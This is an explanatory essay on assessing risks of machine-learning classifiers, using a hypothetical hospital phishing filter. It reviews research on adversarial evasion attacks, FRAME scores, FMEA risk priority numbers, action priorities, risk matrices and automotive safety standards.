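People who attack computer networks have fewer chances to practise. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026; first released in 2023) examines attacks on classifiers that look for malicious network traffic. Outsiders can't see the classifier's output, so they can't learn from their failures. They can alter their traffic blindly, which gives inconsistent results, or practise on a stand-in model. In the paper's experiments, regular retraining on new data also made attacks less effective. This is only partly reassuring for the hospital, because a thief can buy a copy of its filter and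 see whether anyone answers his messages.

The same two researchers note in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. They cite Apruzzese and colleagues' paper for this, so their statement is not a second, more recent observation.

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) criticise researchers for assuming that attackers have powers they are unlikely to have. Kevin Eykholt had earlier led the experiment with stickers on road signs. One of the paper's examples is a published attack on software that flags hospital staff who open patient records without good reason. The attack assumes a doctor or nurse who knows the detection model completely and knows much of what colleagues have looked up. Eykholt and colleagues calculate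 that knowing 30% of one week's log would mean knowing about 24,700 requests, whereas a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140. An employee with enough access to learn the rest could probably bypass the software.

They also reviewed four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Three were the work of researchers or a company's own testers, including the imitation of Proofpoint's filter, and only one was a crime. In 2018, two fraudsters in China made lifelike moving images from photographs of other people's faces. They used a modified phone to feed these images into a facial recognition system without going through the camera, and a shell company then issued fake tax invoices. Eykholt and colleagues describe this as closer to brute force than to a calculated attack.

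### Whether sophisticated attacks are rare

Many people infer from this evidence that sophisticated attacks on classifiers are rare. Researchers looked in several places where they would expect such attacks and found crude tricks instead. There is also an economic explanation. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan argue in *SpacePhish* that attackers prefer the cheapest method that works, and attackers have little reason to compute anything while misspelling a brand's name works. However, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese and colleagues, concludes that the claim in its title cannot yet be proved.

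The most successful attacks are the hardest to see, because a page that completely fools the phishing detector never reaches its human analysts. If only 1% of the pages that thieves have altered by calculation reach the analysts, and the analysts recognise every one they get, then finding none in a month is compatible with up to about 300 having passed the detector. If 10% reach the analysts, the limit is about 30. The sample can therefore rule out very large numbers of sophisticated attacks but not a few hundred, which could matter a great deal to a single hospital. Incident reports have a similar gap, because a victim is likely to report a stolen password without knowing that a classifier failed first.

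An attacker's preparation may be easier to detect than a successful attack. When Eykholt and colleagues attacked an ordinary image classifier without access to its internals, they needed 63 queries on average, most of them nearly identical. A monitor that stored the last 50 queries detected 76 of 100 such attacks. An attacker could usually escape detection by putting enough unrelated queries between the suspicious ones, but this took more queries and a lucky guess about how many the monitor stored. If a service keeps such records and finds no probing, that is better evidence that an attack is unlikely than a lack of reported incidents. However, the records won't include any trace of an attacker who practises without querying the service.

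Another objection is that automation makes sophisticated attacks easier. In a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, people tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their own expertise. The winning team submitted last and the third-placed team first, so using fewer queries may have taken more time. *Raze to the Ground* (2023) describes a program that changes a page's code at random, keeps the changes that help, and defeats research detectors with about 30 queries. The tasks differ too much to compare directly, but the program doesn't need a skilled person to guide it. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) makes the same point about malicious software, which automatic methods can alter on a large scale.

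A search like this also doesn't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, and assumes that he otherwise works much like one who calculates gradients. Someone looking only for signs of gradient calculations could miss him.

Criminals may not have to run the search themselves. Netcraft, which sells protection against phishing, claims that criminals can now buy "cloaking" as a service. The software checks each visitor, shows the phishing page only to likely victims, and shows security scanners something harmless. This hides the page from the classifier instead of fooling it, but if the claim is right, it lets unskilled criminals use a fairly advanced method.

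The evidence above concerns what attackers could do with few resources, and doesn't measure how often they have done it. The large collections of real phishing pages do record actual attacks, but they date from 2021 to 2023, so they are poor evidence about thieves who can now have software write and rewrite their messages. It is reasonable to believe that calculated attacks were a small part of phishing in 2022, but there is much less reason to believe this of 2026.

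The attacker's method hardly affects the hospital's budget, because a misspelt name that gets through costs as much as a calculated change. The field evidence gives no reason to lower the estimate that 40% of campaigns get through. If anything, it shows that getting through can be easy.

However, a thief who uses crude tricks may lose some victims. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people real phishing pages that a security company's detector had failed to block, without telling them the study was about phishing. Some well-made pages fooled most participants, including IT experts, but most people easily recognised other pages. The hospital should therefore expect staff to act on fewer than 10% of campaigns that use clumsy messages.

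### Rating how easy an attack is

Assessors who can't count attempts often rate how easy an attack would be. The car industry does this under *Road vehicles: Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), a standard better known as ISO/SAE 21434. It defines attack feasibility as the ease with which someone could successfully carry out the steps of an attack. One of the methods it offers considers five things: the time an attacker needs, his expertise, how closely guarded the necessary knowledge is, his window of opportunity, and his equipment. An annex suggests points for each, with more points for a harder attack:

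| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-built 7, several custom-built kinds 9 |

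The assessor adds up the points. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The thief with a copy of the hospital's filter needs a week (1) and some proficiency (3). All the knowledge is public (0), he can practise as often as he likes (0), and the copy counts as specialised equipment (4). His total is 8, so the feasibility is high. An outsider who wants to plant a backdoor in the vendor's training system might need six months (17), expert skill (6), strictly confidential knowledge (11) and a difficult break-in (10), but only an ordinary computer (0). That total is 44, so the feasibility is very low. A dishonest employee of the vendor could plant the same backdoor within a month (4) with the same skill (6) and easy access (1), and he already has the knowledge (0). His total is 11, so the feasibility is high.

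The method makes assessors state what an attack would require, so they can argue about each factor separately. It also shows where a safeguard would help. For example, if the vendor sold its filter only to organisations whose identity it had checked, the thief would find it harder to get a copy.

The points need some care because those for time jump sharply once an attack takes more than a month. If the thief needs four weeks, his total is 11 and the feasibility is high. If he needs five weeks, it is 24 and the feasibility is low. The ratings also go out of date. Once somebody publishes a program that carries out an attack, the attack can suddenly require less expertise and time than it did when it was rated.

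An attack's feasibility also doesn't determine how often it will happen. The thief's attack and the employee's both have a high feasibility rating, but thousands of people might try the first, and perhaps one of the vendor's few engineers in a generation would try the second. And an attack that takes six months may be certain to happen if a rich enough organisation wants the result. The standard combines the feasibility rating with an impact rating, for instance in a risk matrix, and doesn't require an estimate of the number of attempts. This may be sensible for a car that is still being designed, since nobody has attacked it yet.

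### FRAME

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) automates much of this work for classifiers and other machine learning systems. People who know the system fill in a questionnaire with one attacker in mind. Software then gives each type of attack a score out of ten, based on its feasibility, its success rate in published research and its impact.

To get the feasibility, the software turns the answers into numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplies the ones that matter for the attack. These might be how easily the attacker can alter the training data and how much of the model's output he can see. It then takes the logarithm and rescales the results, so that the most feasible attack on the system gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0. The success rate comes from a collection of academic papers, with preference for experiments on similar systems. The likelihood is then

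$$\text{likelihood} = \text{rescaled feasibility} \times \text{published success rate}.$$

FRAME calculates likelihood separately for digital and physical attacks and combines the two. The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so two hospitals that give the same answers get the same scores, even if thieves attack one every week and never attack the other. FRAME's likelihood is closer to the chance that an attack succeeds if a particular attacker tries it, so the hospital would still have to estimate how often that attacker will try.

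The rescaling causes a different problem because it hides improvements that make every attack harder by the same factor. Suppose three attacks on the hospital's filter have feasibilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005. The logarithm and rescaling turn these into 1, 0.5 and 0. If the hospital then improves its security until each attack is a tenth as feasible, the feasibilities fall to 0.05, 0.005 and 0.0005, but the rescaled values are still 1, 0.5 and 0 (ignoring a tiny constant that prevents taking the logarithm of zero).

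The scores can therefore rank attacks on one system, but they are a poor basis for comparing two systems or checking whether one has improved. Shapira and colleagues nevertheless attribute the high scores in one of their tests, up to 7.389, to how that kind of system works.

The printed formula for impact also appears to contain a mistake. If an attack has several effects, each with a severity between 0 and 1, the fifth equation in the paper gives the total impact as

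$$I = \prod_i (1 - \text{severity}_i).$$

For severities of 0.8 and 0.5, the formula gives $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10$. According to the text, the impact increases with the number and severity of the effects, but under this formula it decreases, and an attack that does no harm gets the highest value, 1. The complement, $1 - 0.10 = 0.90$, would behave as the text describes. The printed formula is probably a misprint, because Shapira and colleagues use the complement correctly when they combine digital and physical attacks, and their published rankings look sensible. Anyone who wants to program the method should look for a corrected version first.

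A language model extracted the success rates from the papers, and when the researchers checked 50 records by hand, the average accuracy score was 0.8. That could mean that most records contain a small error or that one in five is useless, and a wrong success rate would matter much more than a wrong date. Fifty-six percent of the publications concern images, so the closest match for an email filter may not be very close. Researchers also seldom publish attacks that fail, so the rates are probably too high.

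Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six systems, which scored customer reviews, classified malware in email, steered traffic in a mobile network, ranked the quality of images, directed satellite beams and judged how relevant products were. People who worked on each system said whether they agreed with the five attacks FRAME ranked highest for it. Three experts on attacks then discussed each result and rated the rankings' accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. This is encouraging, but the experts saw FRAME's rankings before giving their own views, and nobody compared the rankings with attacks that had taken place. The experts also suggested asking how many queries an attack needs, since monitoring may catch an attacker who makes many.

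An extension for testing safeguards counts an attack's success rate twice. To show the effect of adversarial training, Shapira and colleagues multiply the attack's score by its success rate after the training. In their example, a score of 6.0 and a new success rate of 30% give 1.8. But the 6.0 already includes the old success rate. If that was 80%, the score should fall only to $6.0 \times 0.3/0.8 = 2.25$. If the training had left the rate at 80%, their method would still have lowered the score from 6.0 to 4.8.

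### Whether an attacker has a probability

All the calculations so far assume that it makes sense to give a number for how often someone will attack. Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, challenged this assumption. He was writing about the formula that US agencies used for terrorism, which has the same form as the hospital's. The central argument runs roughly like this:

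1. To compare defences with this formula, an analyst needs a probability of attack that stays the same whichever defence the organisation chooses.
2. An intelligent attacker chooses his target and method by comparing what he can expect from each.
3. What he can expect depends on the defences.
4. So a change in the defences can change his choice, and with it the probability of each attack.
5. The analyst therefore has no fixed probability to put into the formula.

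Suppose the hospital buys a safeguard that stops every targeted email. By the formula, it saves $480,000 a year. But the thieves may start phoning employees and pretending to be the IT desk. If 3% of these phone campaigns succeed, compared with 4% of the email campaigns, six phone campaigns a year would cost $360,000 on average, and the safeguard would save only $120,000. It could also save more than $480,000 if it led thieves to leave the hospital's other systems alone.

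Cox also objected that the formula ignores correlations between its factors. For example, attackers try more often when they expect to succeed. Suppose that in half of all years thieves know a trick that usually works, and they run ten campaigns, of which 70% succeed. In the other years they run two, of which 10% succeed. The averages are six campaigns a year and a 40% success rate, as the hospital assumed, and multiplying them gives 2.4 successes a year. But the true average is $(7 + 0.2)/2 = 3.6$, so the expected annual loss is $720,000 rather than $480,000.

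In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Barry Ezell and colleagues defended probabilities as one useful method among several. The natural reply to Cox is that an adaptive attacker is no obstacle if a probability describes what an analyst knows rather than a fixed tendency in the attacker. People estimate the chances of other people's decisions all the time, for example when a shop considers whether a rival will match its prices. The rival's response depends on the shop's own price, so the shop should estimate the chance separately for each price.

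This reply seems right. The argument shows that the probability of attack depends on the defence, but an analyst can still estimate a probability for each defence. The hospital can estimate six email campaigns a year with its present filter, then make new estimates of email and phone campaigns for each safeguard it considers. But analysts then lose the convenience that made the formula popular, which was that they could estimate the threat once and reuse the estimate. This approach also doesn't make anyone good at estimating, and an expert who says "six" may have little more evidence than one who says "fifteen".

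Cox preferred to model how the attacker would respond. Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues had done this for spam filters in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), which treats spam filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter's designer. The spammer gains something if his message gets through but loses something with each change he makes to it. He finds the changes that would get it past the filter with the smallest total loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain. The designer works out what the spammer will do and adjusts the filter accordingly. In the paper's experiments, a filter built this way did much better against such a spammer than one trained in the usual way.

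The simplified filter from the discussion of evasion illustrates this game. It quarantines a message if $z$ is zero or more, and the thief needs four changes to get through. Suppose each change costs him $50, in time and in readers who no longer believe the message, and getting through is worth $250 to him. Four changes cost $200, so he attacks. If the hospital instead quarantines everything with $z$ of −0.5 or more, he has to remove three suspicious words and add three ordinary ones. Six changes cost $300, so he gives up. Attackers could still evade the stricter filter, but those with his costs and payoff would lose money doing so. The hospital would also quarantine more legitimate mail.

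This calculation doesn't use a probability of attack, but it does depend on the hospital's guess of what a successful message is worth to the thief. If it is worth $350, he attacks anyway, and the hospital has only made work harder for its own staff. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew the other's costs, which is rarely true when one side is a criminal. They also mainly considered one round, but a real spammer can respond to the new filter.

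If the hospital doesn't know what the thieves stand to gain, it needs probabilities again. Suppose it thinks that half of the six campaigns come from thieves who value success at $250 and half from thieves who value it at $400. The stricter filter should then deter three campaigns and leave three. This is the kind of estimate of attempts that Ezell and colleagues defend, but it comes from a model of the attackers and changes with the defence, as Cox said it should.

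The hospital may also manage with a less exact estimate. Each targeted campaign costs it $80,000 on average, so a safeguard that halves the campaigns' success rate saves $40,000 per campaign. If the safeguard costs $120,000 a year, it pays for itself when there are more than three campaigns a year, as long as the thieves don't switch to another method. The staff can then debate whether to expect more or fewer than three campaigns, which is easier to settle than whether to expect six or fifteen.

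## Combining severity and likelihood into a ranking

The hospital now has a yearly cost for each of three failures: $547,500 for the bulk phishing its filter misses, $480,000 for targeted phishing and about $182,000 for urgent mail in quarantine. Most organisations have no such figures, so they rate each failure on a few short scales and combine the ratings into a score, a colour or a class. This is quick, but the ranking can depend as much on how they combine the ratings as on the failures themselves.

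### The risk priority number

A traditional FMEA rates every failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D). Their product is the risk priority number:

$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D.$$

The risk priority number is the product of the severity, likelihood and detection ratings, each scored from 1 to 10. It runs from 1 to 1,000, and teams usually deal with the highest numbers first. A high detection rating means the failure will probably go unnoticed.

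*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* works through an example from a clinic where a model marks organs or tumours on scans and physicians use the result to choose a treatment. Its occurrence scale runs from failures in under 0.01% of cases to failures in over 5%. Severity runs from no effect to catastrophic, and detection from a chance below 1 in 10,000 that the failure stays hidden to a chance above 20%. The worksheet gives three causes of a wrong prediction:

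| Cause | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Input of a kind the model can't handle | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Model that is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

Most of the difference comes from detection. Staff will almost certainly notice a hardware failure, and an unsuitable input tends to produce a result that looks wrong. But when a model overlooks a tumour, its output can look just like the output for a healthy patient, so nothing prompts anyone to check, and the detection rating is 10. The paper assigns these ratings without testing a model, cautiously assuming that a model is not robust until somebody shows otherwise.

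In a later part of the same worksheet, which covers the physicians who interpret the scans, a wrong output from the model gets 6 for occurrence, 10 for severity and only 2 for detection, which multiply to 120. The paper argues that a clinic can lower the model's own detection rating if its physicians reliably recognise the model's errors. That is reasonable if they read each scan independently. If they look only where the model has marked something, they will miss any tumour the model missed, and the detection rating should stay at 10.

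Manufacturers developed the detection rating for inspections that catch a bad part before it moves on. A mail filter has no such inspection, because the mail server acts on each label immediately. A variant called FMEA-MSR (for monitoring and system response) fits classifiers better. According to VDA, it rates how often a failure occurs in the customer's use and how well the system can detect the failure and respond, for instance with a warning or a fallback. It still covers only operating conditions that someone has anticipated.

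### Why multiplying ratings misleads

Suppose one failure has a severity of 9, an occurrence of 2 and a detection rating of 3. Its RPN is 54. Another has a severity of 3, an occurrence of 5 and a detection rating of 4, so its RPN is 60. A team that handles the highest RPN first will deal with a minor nuisance before a failure that might cripple someone.

The ratings are only ranks, but multiplying them treats a severity of 9 as three times as bad as a severity of 3. *Managing uncertainty of expert's assessment in FMEA with the belief divergence measure* uses an occurrence scale with uneven steps. Going from rank 2 (one failure in 150,000 cases) to rank 3 (one in 15,000) makes a failure ten times as frequent, while going from rank 9 (one in 3) to rank 10 (at least one in 2) may make it only one and a half times as frequent. A failure at rank 10 happens at least 200 times as often as one at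 rank 5 (one in 400), but its risk priority number (RPN) is only twice as high if the other ratings are equal.

If every step on both scales meant ten times as much, the frequency would be proportional to $10^O$ and the harm to $10^S$. The risk would then be proportional to

$$10^O \times 10^S = 10^{O+S},$$

so the team should add the ranks. Ranks of 9 and 1 add up to 10, while 5 and 4 add up to 9, which means a tenth of the risk. Multiplying gives 9 and 20 and reverses the order.

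Scales also differ between organisations. A failure in 6% of cases would get the top occurrence rating at the imaging clinic but only about a 7 on the scale just described. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* collected 475 high-risk failure modes with RPNs from published studies. The studies defined their scales differently, and the review warns readers not to analyse the collected ratings. An RPN, like FRAME's score for attacks, can at best rank the failures within one analysis.

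An RPN can look plausible even when the ratings behind it are wrong. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* compared published expert ratings with one radiation clinic's own records. For inaccurate outlines of organs on a scan, the experts rated occurrence 6, detection 5 and severity 6.2, for an RPN of 186. The clinic's records implied 10 for both occurrence and detection, but typical severity was only about 2 because staff had recorded every trivial slip. That gave an RPN of 200, close to the experts' figure, even though the records described frequent, harmless errors rather than occasional ones with real consequences.

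### The car industry's action priorities

In 2019 the AIAG-VDA handbook introduced an alternative to the product, a table that assigns each combination of ratings a high, medium or low "action priority". A team must reduce a high-priority failure or write down why the present controls are enough. It should do the same for a medium one, and may leave a low one alone. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, condensed the handbook's pages of tables into one grid, which comes to this:

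| Occurrence | Severity 2–3 | Severity 4–6 | Severity 7–8 | Severity 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | Low; medium if D is 5 or more | Medium; high if D is 5 or more | High | High |
| 6–7 | Low | Medium; low if D is 1 | High | High |
| 4–5 | Low | Low; medium if D is 7 or more | Medium; high if D is 7 or more | High; medium if D is 1 |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Low; medium if D is 5 or more | Low; medium if D is 5 or 6; high if D is 7 or more |
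| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

This table gives the most weight to severity and the least to detection. A severity of 1 always gives a low priority. Ratings of 10, 6 and 2 for severity, occurrence and detection give an RPN of 120, as do ratings of 2, 6 and 10, but the table gives the dangerous failure a high priority and the barely noticeable one a low priority.

The table helps less with the pair whose RPNs are 54 and 60. It gives both a low priority, so the minor failure no longer outranks the grave one but still ties with it. The imaging model that isn't robust has the highest RPN in its worksheet but gets only a medium priority because its occurrence rating is 3.

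Barsalou also simulated 10,000 random sets of ratings. Of these, 3,199 had a high action priority and 5,141 had an RPN of at least 100, a cut-off that some companies use. He concludes that a company could save effort by acting only on the high priorities. But the two methods often gave conflicting results. Of the simulated failures, 625 had a low priority but an RPN of 100 or more, and 249 had a high priority but an RPN below 100. Barsalou says that a real FMEA should never use such a cut-off. The simulated ratings were also spread evenly from 1 to 10, which real ratings seldom are. Because the simulation included no actual failures, it can't show whether the work saved was unnecessary.

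Engineers still disagree about the table. *Improvement of the Risk Assessment System Based on the FMEA Action Priority* (Panyukov, Nenashev and colleagues, 2024) proposes two replacements that divide all three scales into the same number of categories. Any such table fixes in advance how to weigh frequency against severity, and a hospital may want to weigh them differently from a carmaker.

VDA, which helped write the handbook, said in 2025 that even the latest version of FMEA has methodological limits for software. It also said that software has no reliable failure probabilities, which usually rules out a quantitative estimate. That is too pessimistic for a classifier's ordinary errors, since a test on labelled examples can measure how often they occur.

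### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with frequency categories along one side and severity categories along the other. Each cell has a priority, often shown as green, yellow or red. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found serious mathematical faults in these grids and noted that little research had tested whether they improve decisions.

Risk matrices have poor resolution because every risk in a cell gets the same rating. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks (for example, less than 10%). A matrix can also rate the smaller of two risks higher. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that such errors can occur even if probability and impact are independent and evenly spread, and become more common when probability falls as impact rises.

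For example, a matrix could divide the chance of a loss at 50% and its size at $500,000. A failure is then low risk if it falls below both thresholds, high risk if it falls above both, and medium risk otherwise.

| Failure | Chance | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $350,000 | $140,000 | Low |
| B | 60% | $150,000 | $90,000 | Medium |
| C | 15% | $600,000 | $90,000 | Medium |

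The matrix ranks the largest of the three risks last. Tossing a coin to rank A and B would be right half the time, but the matrix always ranks them wrongly. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. This pattern is a concern for classifiers, which often make many minor mistakes and a few disastrous ones.

Numbering the categories adds another problem. The Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) reports that there is no standard for how to use the scores, so some matrices number the categories upwards and others downwards, which can reverse the ranking. Suppose both scales have five categories, with 5 the worst, and the two ratings are multiplied. A failure rated 4 and 2 scores 8, and one rated 3 and 3 scores 9, so the second seems worse. If 1 is the worst instead, the first failure is rated 2 and 4, and the second is still rated 3 and 3. The scores are still 8 and 9, but a lower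 score is now worse, so the first failure seems worse.

Cox's remaining objections are to how people fill in a matrix and how they use the result. Two people can rate the same uncertain consequence differently, for example if one is thinking of the usual outcome and the other of the worst. A priority level is also a poor basis for dividing up a budget, since it doesn't include what each remedy costs or how much it would help.

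Julian Talbot (2018) defends risk matrices. He accepts that they can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, but finds them effective for getting timely results in a workshop and for presenting complicated information briefly. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people praise them most when there is little or no data. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* rejects a similar argument, that officials are more likely to use simple ratings in a crisis because they need less data. It objects that the ratings can reverse the true order of risks and hide that one risk is many times larger than another.

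Thin data is a weaker reason to use a risk matrix than it seems, because a team that can choose a row of the matrix has already estimated a range. For example, a team that can't say whether a loss will happen once in three years or once in ten may still agree on "less than once a year". It could multiply that range by a range of losses instead of converting it to a colour, which takes a few minutes longer and shows how uncertain the result is. A matrix is still a decent way to separate trivial risks from serious ones in a long list, but not to rank the serious ones.

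### Integrity levels for cars

ISO 26262 rates each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability, then combines the three ratings. Severity runs from S1 to S3. Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and measures how common the driving situation is. E4 situations take up more than 10% of driving time, E3 between 1% and 10%, and E2 less than 1%, while E1 situations are ones that most drivers hardly ever meet. Controllability is C1 if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could. A table in the standard converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). The level follows from the sum of the three numbers: 10 gives D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals are classed as "quality management", as Qualcomm's motorway example was. If any rating is zero, no ASIL is necessary.

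Adding the ratings makes more sense here than multiplying them does in an RPN, because one step in exposure or controllability is often roughly a tenfold change.

The result depends heavily on how engineers describe the situation. If a detector misses a stopped lorry on a motorway, the crash could be fatal (S3) and the driver has no time to react (C3). Engineers who describe the situation as "driving on a motorway" may count it as more than 10% of driving time (E4), which gives level D. Describing it as "a stopped vehicle ahead on a motorway" reduces its share to less than 1% (E2) and the level to B. The standard warns engineers not to divide situations so finely that the level becomes inappropriately low.

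An integrity level also leaves out how often the detector fails. A detector that misses one lorry in ten gets the same level as one that misses one in a million, because the level sets how strict the development and testing must be. It is a requirement for the finished car, so it doesn't measure the current risk.

### Accidents and attacks in one analysis

The car industry analyses accidents and attacks separately. A hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) under ISO 26262 produces integrity levels, and a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) under ISO/SAE 21434 combines the impact of an attack with its feasibility. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) joins the two analyses for the camera software of cars that drive themselves at least some of the time.

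Both halves start from the same description of the system, which takes in camera images and sends a list of objects or a labelled map of the scene to the software that plans the car's movements. In the HARA half, analysts work out how each of the five weaknesses that Sämann and colleagues named could make the software malfunction. In the TARA half, they list what needs protection, such as the camera data, the network's behaviour and its outputs. They then write down and rate the hazards in the HARA and the attack scenarios in the TARA. The HARA ends in safety goals and the TARA in decisions about how to treat each risk.

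For lack of robustness, the TARA has three scenarios:

| Attack | Feasibility | Risk | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a crafted object in the scene | Medium: physical access | High | Robust training, detection |
| Add manipulated images to the training data | High: easy injection | High | Monitor the integrity of the data |
| Put a sticker on a vehicle so that the network sees an empty road | Medium: physical proximity | High | Physical robustness, adversarial training |

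Some of the reasons are debatable. "Easy injection" would suit a company that trains on pictures from the public, but an outsider would struggle to get images into a carefully guarded collection. Needing to be near the target is only a slight obstacle on a public road, where anyone can drive a car with a sticker on it. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they based the ratings on their own judgement, not on incident data or a panel of experts.

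The HARA half also includes an attack, since its hazard for lack of robustness is a misclassification caused by crafted inputs. Controllability is rated C3 because a fully automated car has no driver to take over. The exposure rating is harder to interpret because it normally measures how much driving time a situation takes up, but an attacker can wait for the right situation or create it. The HARA would be clearer if it used unintended disturbances, such as glare or a dirty lens, and left crafted inputs to the TARA.

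### Can an attack be difficult because its input is rare?

Pavlitska and colleagues also consider an attacker who exploits poor generalisation by presenting a car with an object that was not in the network's training data. They rate the feasibility of this attack as medium, citing "rare input".

Rarity is a good reason for a low rating when nobody is choosing the inputs. If one car in a million encounters a sofa on the motorway, few cars will hit one by accident. But an attacker can put a sofa there, and the rarity of sofas on motorways doesn't make this any harder. It may even help the attacker, because the network was probably trained on few such examples.

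ISO/SAE 21434 rates the time, knowledge and access an attacker needs as separate factors, so rarity isn't needed to represent the work of finding an object that the network fails on. That work does affect feasibility, since most unfamiliar objects may cause no trouble and an attacker without a copy of the network can't easily tell which ones will. If he can find a suitable object within a month (4 points), with some proficiency (3), restricted knowledge (3), easy access to a road (1) and ordinary equipment (0), the total is 11 and the feasibility is high. If he needs up to six months (17), the total is 24 and the feasibility is low. Either rating could be right, and neither depends on how often the object turns up by itself.

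The overall risk in this scenario is already high, so a higher feasibility rating would not change it. The reason for a higher rating still matters when choosing a remedy. An engineer who thinks the problem is that the objects are rare may add the most common missing objects to the training data. This should prevent many accidents, but the attacker can use an object that is still missing.

### The hospital's worksheet

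The hospital can rate its three failures on the occurrence, severity and detection scales from *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability*. An occurrence rating of 10 means the failure happens more than once per eight-hour shift, 9 means once a day, 5 means once in three months and 3 means once in two years. The severity ratings include 4 (very low), 5 (low), 8 (very high and irretrievable) and 10 (dangerous without warning). A detection rating of 1 means the chance of detecting the failure is above 90%, 2 means it is between 80% and 90%, and 10 means it is below 10%.

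The filter misses ten bulk phishing messages a day (occurrence 10), and a typical theft costs $5,000 (severity 5). It quarantines one urgent message a day (occurrence 9), which usually leads to repeated tests (severity 4). About 2.4 targeted campaigns a year get through (occurrence 5), and each loss is $2 million (severity 8). The hospital and these ratings are invented.

Detection is harder to rate because it could mean two things. If it means preventing the harm, bulk phishing gets 1, since 97% of missed messages do no damage. Targeted phishing gets 2, since staff don't act on 90% of the campaigns that get through. Urgent mail gets 10, because every delay does harm. If detection instead means noticing the filter's mistake, both kinds of phishing would get 10 if employees reported fewer than 10% of the phishing messages they received. Urgent mail would get 1 if the technician found nearly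 all the urgent messages in quarantine, even if often too late.

| Failure | Expected loss a year | RPN if D means preventing the harm | RPN if D means noticing the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed bulk phishing | $547,500 | 10 × 5 × 1 = 50 | 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 |
| Targeted phishing | $480,000 | 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 | 5 × 8 × 10 = 400 |
| Quarantined urgent mail | about $182,000 | 9 × 4 × 10 = 360 | 9 × 4 × 1 = 36 |

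The RPNs in the last column follow the order of the expected losses, and those in the column before it exactly reverse that order. Two careful teams, each with a sensible definition of detection, could therefore fill in the same worksheet and get opposite rankings. The action priority table has the same problem. Under the narrower meaning of detection, preventing harm, it gives urgent mail a high priority and phishing a medium one. Under the other meaning, it gives phishing a high priority and urgent mail a medium one.

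A matrix for the hospital might look like this:

| Losses a year | Under $1,000 each | $1,000 to $100,000 each | Over $100,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | Medium | High | High |
| 1 to 100 | Low | Medium | High |
| Fewer than 1 | Low | Low | Medium |

The matrix rates bulk phishing, which causes about 110 losses a year of $5,000 each, as high. It rates urgent mail, with about 365 losses a year of $500 each, and targeted phishing, with one loss of $2 million about every four years, as medium, although targeted phishing costs more than twice as much per year as urgent mail. Bulk phishing is only just above the threshold for high. The hospital's test of the filter was compatible with anything from 50 to 200 bulk phishing losses a year, and with 95 the matrix would rate all three failures as medium and so would not rank them.

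### Adding a small chance of death

The expected loss of $182,000 for urgent mail leaves out the risk to patients. If one in 1,000 delayed urgent messages leads to a death, and the hospital again values a life at $10 million, the expected loss rises to about $3.8 million a year. Urgent mail then moves from last to first in the ranking, with about seven times the expected loss of bulk phishing.

The scores barely reflect this. The hospital might give the deaths a separate line with a severity of 10 and an occurrence of 3, which corresponds to about one death every 2.7 years. If detection means preventing the harm, the detection score is also 10 and the RPN is 3 × 10 × 10 = 300. That is below the 360 for the repeated tests, although the deaths account for about twenty times as much expected loss. In the matrix, the deaths fall into the bottom right cell and are rated medium, below bulk phishing.

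The expected losses have their own weakness, which is that they look more certain than they are. The range for bulk phishing comes from the test on 500 messages, the range for targeted phishing from supposing between one and twenty campaigns a year, and the range for urgent mail from a chance of death between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000:

| Failure | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Missed bulk phishing | $260,000 | $1 million |
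| Targeted phishing | $80,000 | $1.6 million |
| Quarantined urgent mail | $220,000 | $3.8 million |

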